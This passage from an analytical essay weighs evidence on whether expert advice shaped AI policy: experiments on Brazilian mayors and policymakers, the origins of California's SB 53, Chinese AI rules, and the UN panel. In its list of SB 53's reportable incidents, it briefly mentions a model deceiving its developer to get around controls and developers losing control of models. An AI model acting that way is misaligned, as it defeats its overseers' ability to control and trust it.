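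Bayes' rule expresses the same reasoning in numbers. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an analyst first gives the scientist's claim a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. The analyst expects to find the email 30% of the time if the claim is true and 1% of the time if it is false. Finding it would multiply the odds by 30 and raise the probability to 88%, while not finding it would lower the probability only to 15%. These inputs are guesses, but stating them lets a critic see which one to dispute.

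Finding no evidence that experts influenced a government decision is informative only if that influence would have left evidence the analyst could find. This is a particular problem for Track II dialogues, which are designed to be deniable and so may leave little record of their influence.

### Signatures, headlines and citations

The number of signatures on a letter measures how much support it has among experts, not how much it affected a government. Press coverage is also a poor measure of that effect, because an event like the Hugging Face breach both produces headlines about experts and worries ministers directly. Coverage and ministers' concern can therefore rise together without either causing the other.

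*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) counts the evidence that people submitted to US federal agencies in comments on AI policy, and finds that commenters differ significantly in how much evidence they cite and what kind. These counts show what evidence agencies received, but not whether they used it. The paper calls for more work on what regulators want from evidence.

Even a citation in a government's own document doesn't show that the cited report changed a decision, because officials can add citations after they have decided. They may also have learned the fact elsewhere. The International AI Safety Report, for example, gathers existing evidence (Bommasani, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, 2025), so an official who cites it could have read the original study months earlier. Counting citations also misses officials who used an idea without naming its source.

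### Experiments on officials

Researchers can avoid much of this investigative work by choosing at random which officials get the advice. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two such experiments, which together covered 2,150 Brazilian municipalities.

The larger experiment concerned letters reminding people to pay their taxes, which earlier trials had shown to work. The researchers randomly picked 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention in late 2016 and invited them to a 45-minute session on those trials, and 37.9% of those invited came. Interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and reached at least one official in 81% of them. About 32% of municipalities whose mayors weren't invited used reminder letters. Attending the session raised that figure by 10.3 percentage points.

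Mayors who chose to attend may have been keener on such policies anyway, so the researchers compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, then scaled up the difference to account for invited mayors who stayed away. Their 10.3-point estimate implies that an invitation alone raised adoption by only about four points. The estimate has a standard error of 5.3, so its 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to almost 21 points. This is encouraging evidence that research can change policy, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

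Hjort and colleagues also could not rule out that a recommendation with no research behind it would have worked equally well. This possibility may matter to scientific panels that refuse to make recommendations.

In the other experiment, 764 officials guessed how much an early-childhood programme would raise test scores. They were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to learn what a real trial had found. After seeing a result, they moved their guesses towards it on average, and moved them further if the study was large, though about a quarter did not change their guesses.

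Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, examined these revisions more closely. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. Only 21% were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a school programme, then assigned probabilities again after seeing hypothetical new results. The researchers randomly varied how precise these results were and whether they were better or worse than the participant expected.

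Participants changed their views more in response to good news than to bad, and gave too little weight to confidence intervals. Together these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the evidence justified, with a range of uncertainty 31% too narrow. Policymakers began more optimistic and more certain than researchers, although they knew less about the programmes. The biases did not differ significantly between the two groups. Hjort and colleagues found no such preference for good news, so it may depend on the setting. Participants gave precision more weight when they saw a sample size instead of a confidence interval, and a panel writing for ministers could easily present its evidence that way.

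In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) report a field experiment on AI policy. Working with a think tank in late 2021, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages, which combined a story, expert information or plain background on the think tank with either an economic or an ethical emphasis. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Compared with the background messages, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better.

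The experiment measured engagement by whether legislators clicked a link or signed up for a webinar, so it tested what gets their attention but not what changes their votes. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, added that legislatures with more staff and resources responded much more. The offices that most needed the help were therefore harder to reach. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT, when an email about AI probably had less competition.

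Expert advice can also spread among politicians after a briefing. Adam Zelizer briefed about 75 members of a state legislature in the American South on real bills and randomly chose what information each received. In its introduction to an interview with him, the Niskanen Center says lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues. A researcher who counted only experts' meetings with lawmakers would miss anyone those colleagues persuaded.

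### From mayors to great powers

A Brazilian mayor can send reminder letters to taxpayers without anyone else's approval, and the letters work regardless of what other towns do. They are cheap and bring in money. Hjort and colleagues chose them partly for those reasons and warned that research might have less influence on costlier or more contentious policies.

Decisions to limit frontier AI differ greatly from the mayors' decision. The value of a precaution may depend on whether a rival takes it too, and several ministries, a legislature and some very rich companies can each obstruct it. The mayors also heard the research at an event run by an association they trusted, whereas an American official may discount a finding because a Chinese laboratory produced it. If people do respond less to bad news, warnings about losing control of AI will tend to have less influence than promises of economic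 growth.

Researchers also cannot repeat the Brazilian experiment on great powers, because there is only one US-China relationship, and even 1,818 municipalities gave an uncertain estimate. The experiments weaken the cynical view that officials ignore research, but their estimates should not be applied to diplomacy.

### Did the Safety Report shape California's SB 53?

Text reused from an expert report can be good evidence that the report influenced a decision, if the text is unusual enough. Tanner and colleagues recorded two claims of this kind about the International AI Safety Report, made by unnamed participants at the Brookings discussion in July 2026. One was that SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, draws on the report and on another that the state commissioned. The other was that the International AI Safety Report's risk categories appear in Chinese AI law.

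SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, makes frontier developers report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
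- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

The Safety Report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. California's law also covers loss of control, but its list of risks is clearly not a copy of the report's, and it omits most of the risks the report calls systemic, such as job losses. In its opening findings, the legislature credits the state's own expert working group and doesn't mention the international report.

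The evidence that the working group influenced legislation is stronger. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill originally covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025, about three weeks after the group published its final report, he added transparency and incident-reporting requirements and said he was following the group's recommendations. The dated drafts and Wiener's statement are close to conclusive evidence of the group's influence, at least on timing.

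The content of SB 53 had older sources. Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, already required developers to report safety incidents when he introduced it in February 2024, before the interim Safety Report existed. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that Bommasani traces to an executive order by President Biden.

The Safety Report probably informed the law indirectly, since the California report cites it and Bommasani helped write both reports. The participants' claim is fair if "draw on" means the Safety Report was part of the background reading for the law, but the legal text gives little support for anything stronger.

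### Do its risk categories appear in Chinese law?

The Chinese claim is wrong if taken literally, because China has no comprehensive AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that the legislature included AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 work plans, but there was still no official draft. On 4 November 2026, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment*, a digest of news reports, still described the legislation as planned.

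The closest statutory provision is Article 20 of China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes it as a general clause under which the government will improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. Article 20 doesn't sort risks into types.

The participants may have been thinking of the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, guidance that a Chinese standards body released in September 2025. Its categories have different names from the Safety Report's. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists them as inherent, application and derivative risks. These roughly cover flaws in the technology, dangers in its use and wider effects on society, so each of the Safety Report's categories has an approximate counterpart.

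The framework and the first full Safety Report are more alike in the risks they cover than in the labels they use. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the framework's coverage of labour-market effects and weapons misuse as a significant evolution, and China Briefing's *China’s Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* notes the addition of loss of control. The Safety Report had covered all three about eight months earlier, and it could have influenced the framework through Andrew Yao, who was one of the report's advisers. But Western companies' safety policies and the International Dialogues on AI Safety also covered several of these dangers. A drafting note that cites the report, or distinctive wording from its Chinese translation, would settle whether the framework drew on it.

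Unofficial drafts add to the confusion. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang and Yang) sets out a proposal by legal scholars, but anyone who saw only the title could easily mistake it for an enacted law.

### Three verdicts

The same procedure can be used to grade the three best-known claims about experts' influence on AI diplomacy. A claim is "probable" if the evidence fits expert influence better than the rival explanations, and "possible" if it fits both about equally well.

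Officials should have begun planning the Bletchley summit after the extinction statement of 30 May 2023 if the statement led Sunak to call it, but they could have begun earlier if the cause was GPT-4 or Britain's wish for a leading role. The government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models in April, so some of the policy change came before the statement, though after the pause letter. It is more plausible that the warnings influenced the summit's agenda, because the summit covered the same subject as the statement. Without them, Britain might well have hosted an AI summit with less focus on catastrophe.

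Later events suggest that experts had no lasting influence on the United States. Bommasani recalls that in 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of addressing the full range of AI risks, including threats to humanity. Her successor dismissed the subject in Paris, although there was more evidence about these risks by then. The reversal was due to the change of administration rather than the state of the science.

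Guterres appointed the Advisory Body that recommended the UN panel, and he may have wanted a panel all along and picked people likely to propose one. Diplomats could also have copied the IPCC without the experts' help. But the resolution contains at least two features that the experts proposed and the IPCC lacks: the panel reports every year, and its text doesn't need government approval. This is evidence of the experts' influence but not proof, since anyone could have seen that AI moves too fast for the IPCC's six-year cycle. Without the experts, governments might still have created a panel, but probably one more like the IPCC.

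The US-China incident channel has the clearest test, but also the least evidence. Xiao Qian proposed communication about AI incidents on 12 May 2026, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. If negotiators were already discussing an incident channel in May or June, the breach can't have given them the idea. If the channel first appears in documents from August, the breach is the better explanation. Even an early draft would not prove that Xiao was the source, since both governments have used hotlines for decades and might have agreed on one anyway.

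| Decision | Strongest evidence for influence | Strongest rival explanation | Verdict | Record that could change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain calls the Bletchley summit | Sunak responded publicly to the extinction statement about a week before the announcement | GPT-4, and a government already seeking a leading role | Possible for holding the summit, probable for its agenda | The first internal paper proposing a summit |
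| Governments create the UN panel | Features that experts proposed and the IPCC lacks are in the resolution | The secretary-general wanted a panel and chose its advocates | Possible for its existence, probable for its design | Successive drafts, with each government's edits |
| The US and China agree on an incident channel | Xiao proposed something very similar four months earlier | The Hugging Face breach, and long experience with hotlines | Possible | Negotiating papers from before 21 July, and any briefing that passed on her proposal |

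If a British government paper had proposed the summit before the pause letter was published, neither of the 2023 warnings could have prompted it. The conclusion that the Advisory Body shaped the UN panel's design would not hold if the drafts showed that a government proposed the annual report first.

### Experts as cover

Governments may also use experts to justify a decision they have already made, or to delay one. This can be hard to detect because the public record looks much the same as when experts change a decision, with a minister appointing a panel, receiving its report and thanking its members.

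Whether experts changed a decision can be judged partly by when the government appointed them and how it treated unwelcome findings. A government that wants to justify a decision tends to appoint experts after making the main choice, exclude the alternatives from their terms of reference, and pick people whose views it knows. It then quotes the passages that support its choice, and keeps its policy if a later edition of the report reaches a different conclusion. A government that wants to delay a decision asks for another study of a question experts have already answered, and sets no date for acting on it.

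China's AI law could be a case of delay. In its March 2026 annual report, the legislature promised only further research on AI legislation (Cao and Jiang, 2026, *Emerging sectors in legislative focus*). In May the State Council said it would speed up comprehensive legislation, but none of the 14 draft laws due for submission is about AI (National Law Review, 2026, *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan*). Officials already had expert drafts. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (AI Safety China) reports that a third group of legal scholars had proposed one. Officials may still have had hard questions to settle, and an outsider can't tell honest research from stalling without knowing what the researchers were asked to find out and by when.

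California shows that early judgments about experts' influence can easily be wrong. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and announced the same day that leading academics would help him develop better rules, which looked like a polite way to drop the issue. A year later he signed a law that followed their report. He may have learned something from it, or he may always have been willing to sign a milder bill and found the report a convenient reason. An analyst could have learned more by asking his office, before the report came out, which findings would lead him to sign a bill and which would lead him to veto one again.
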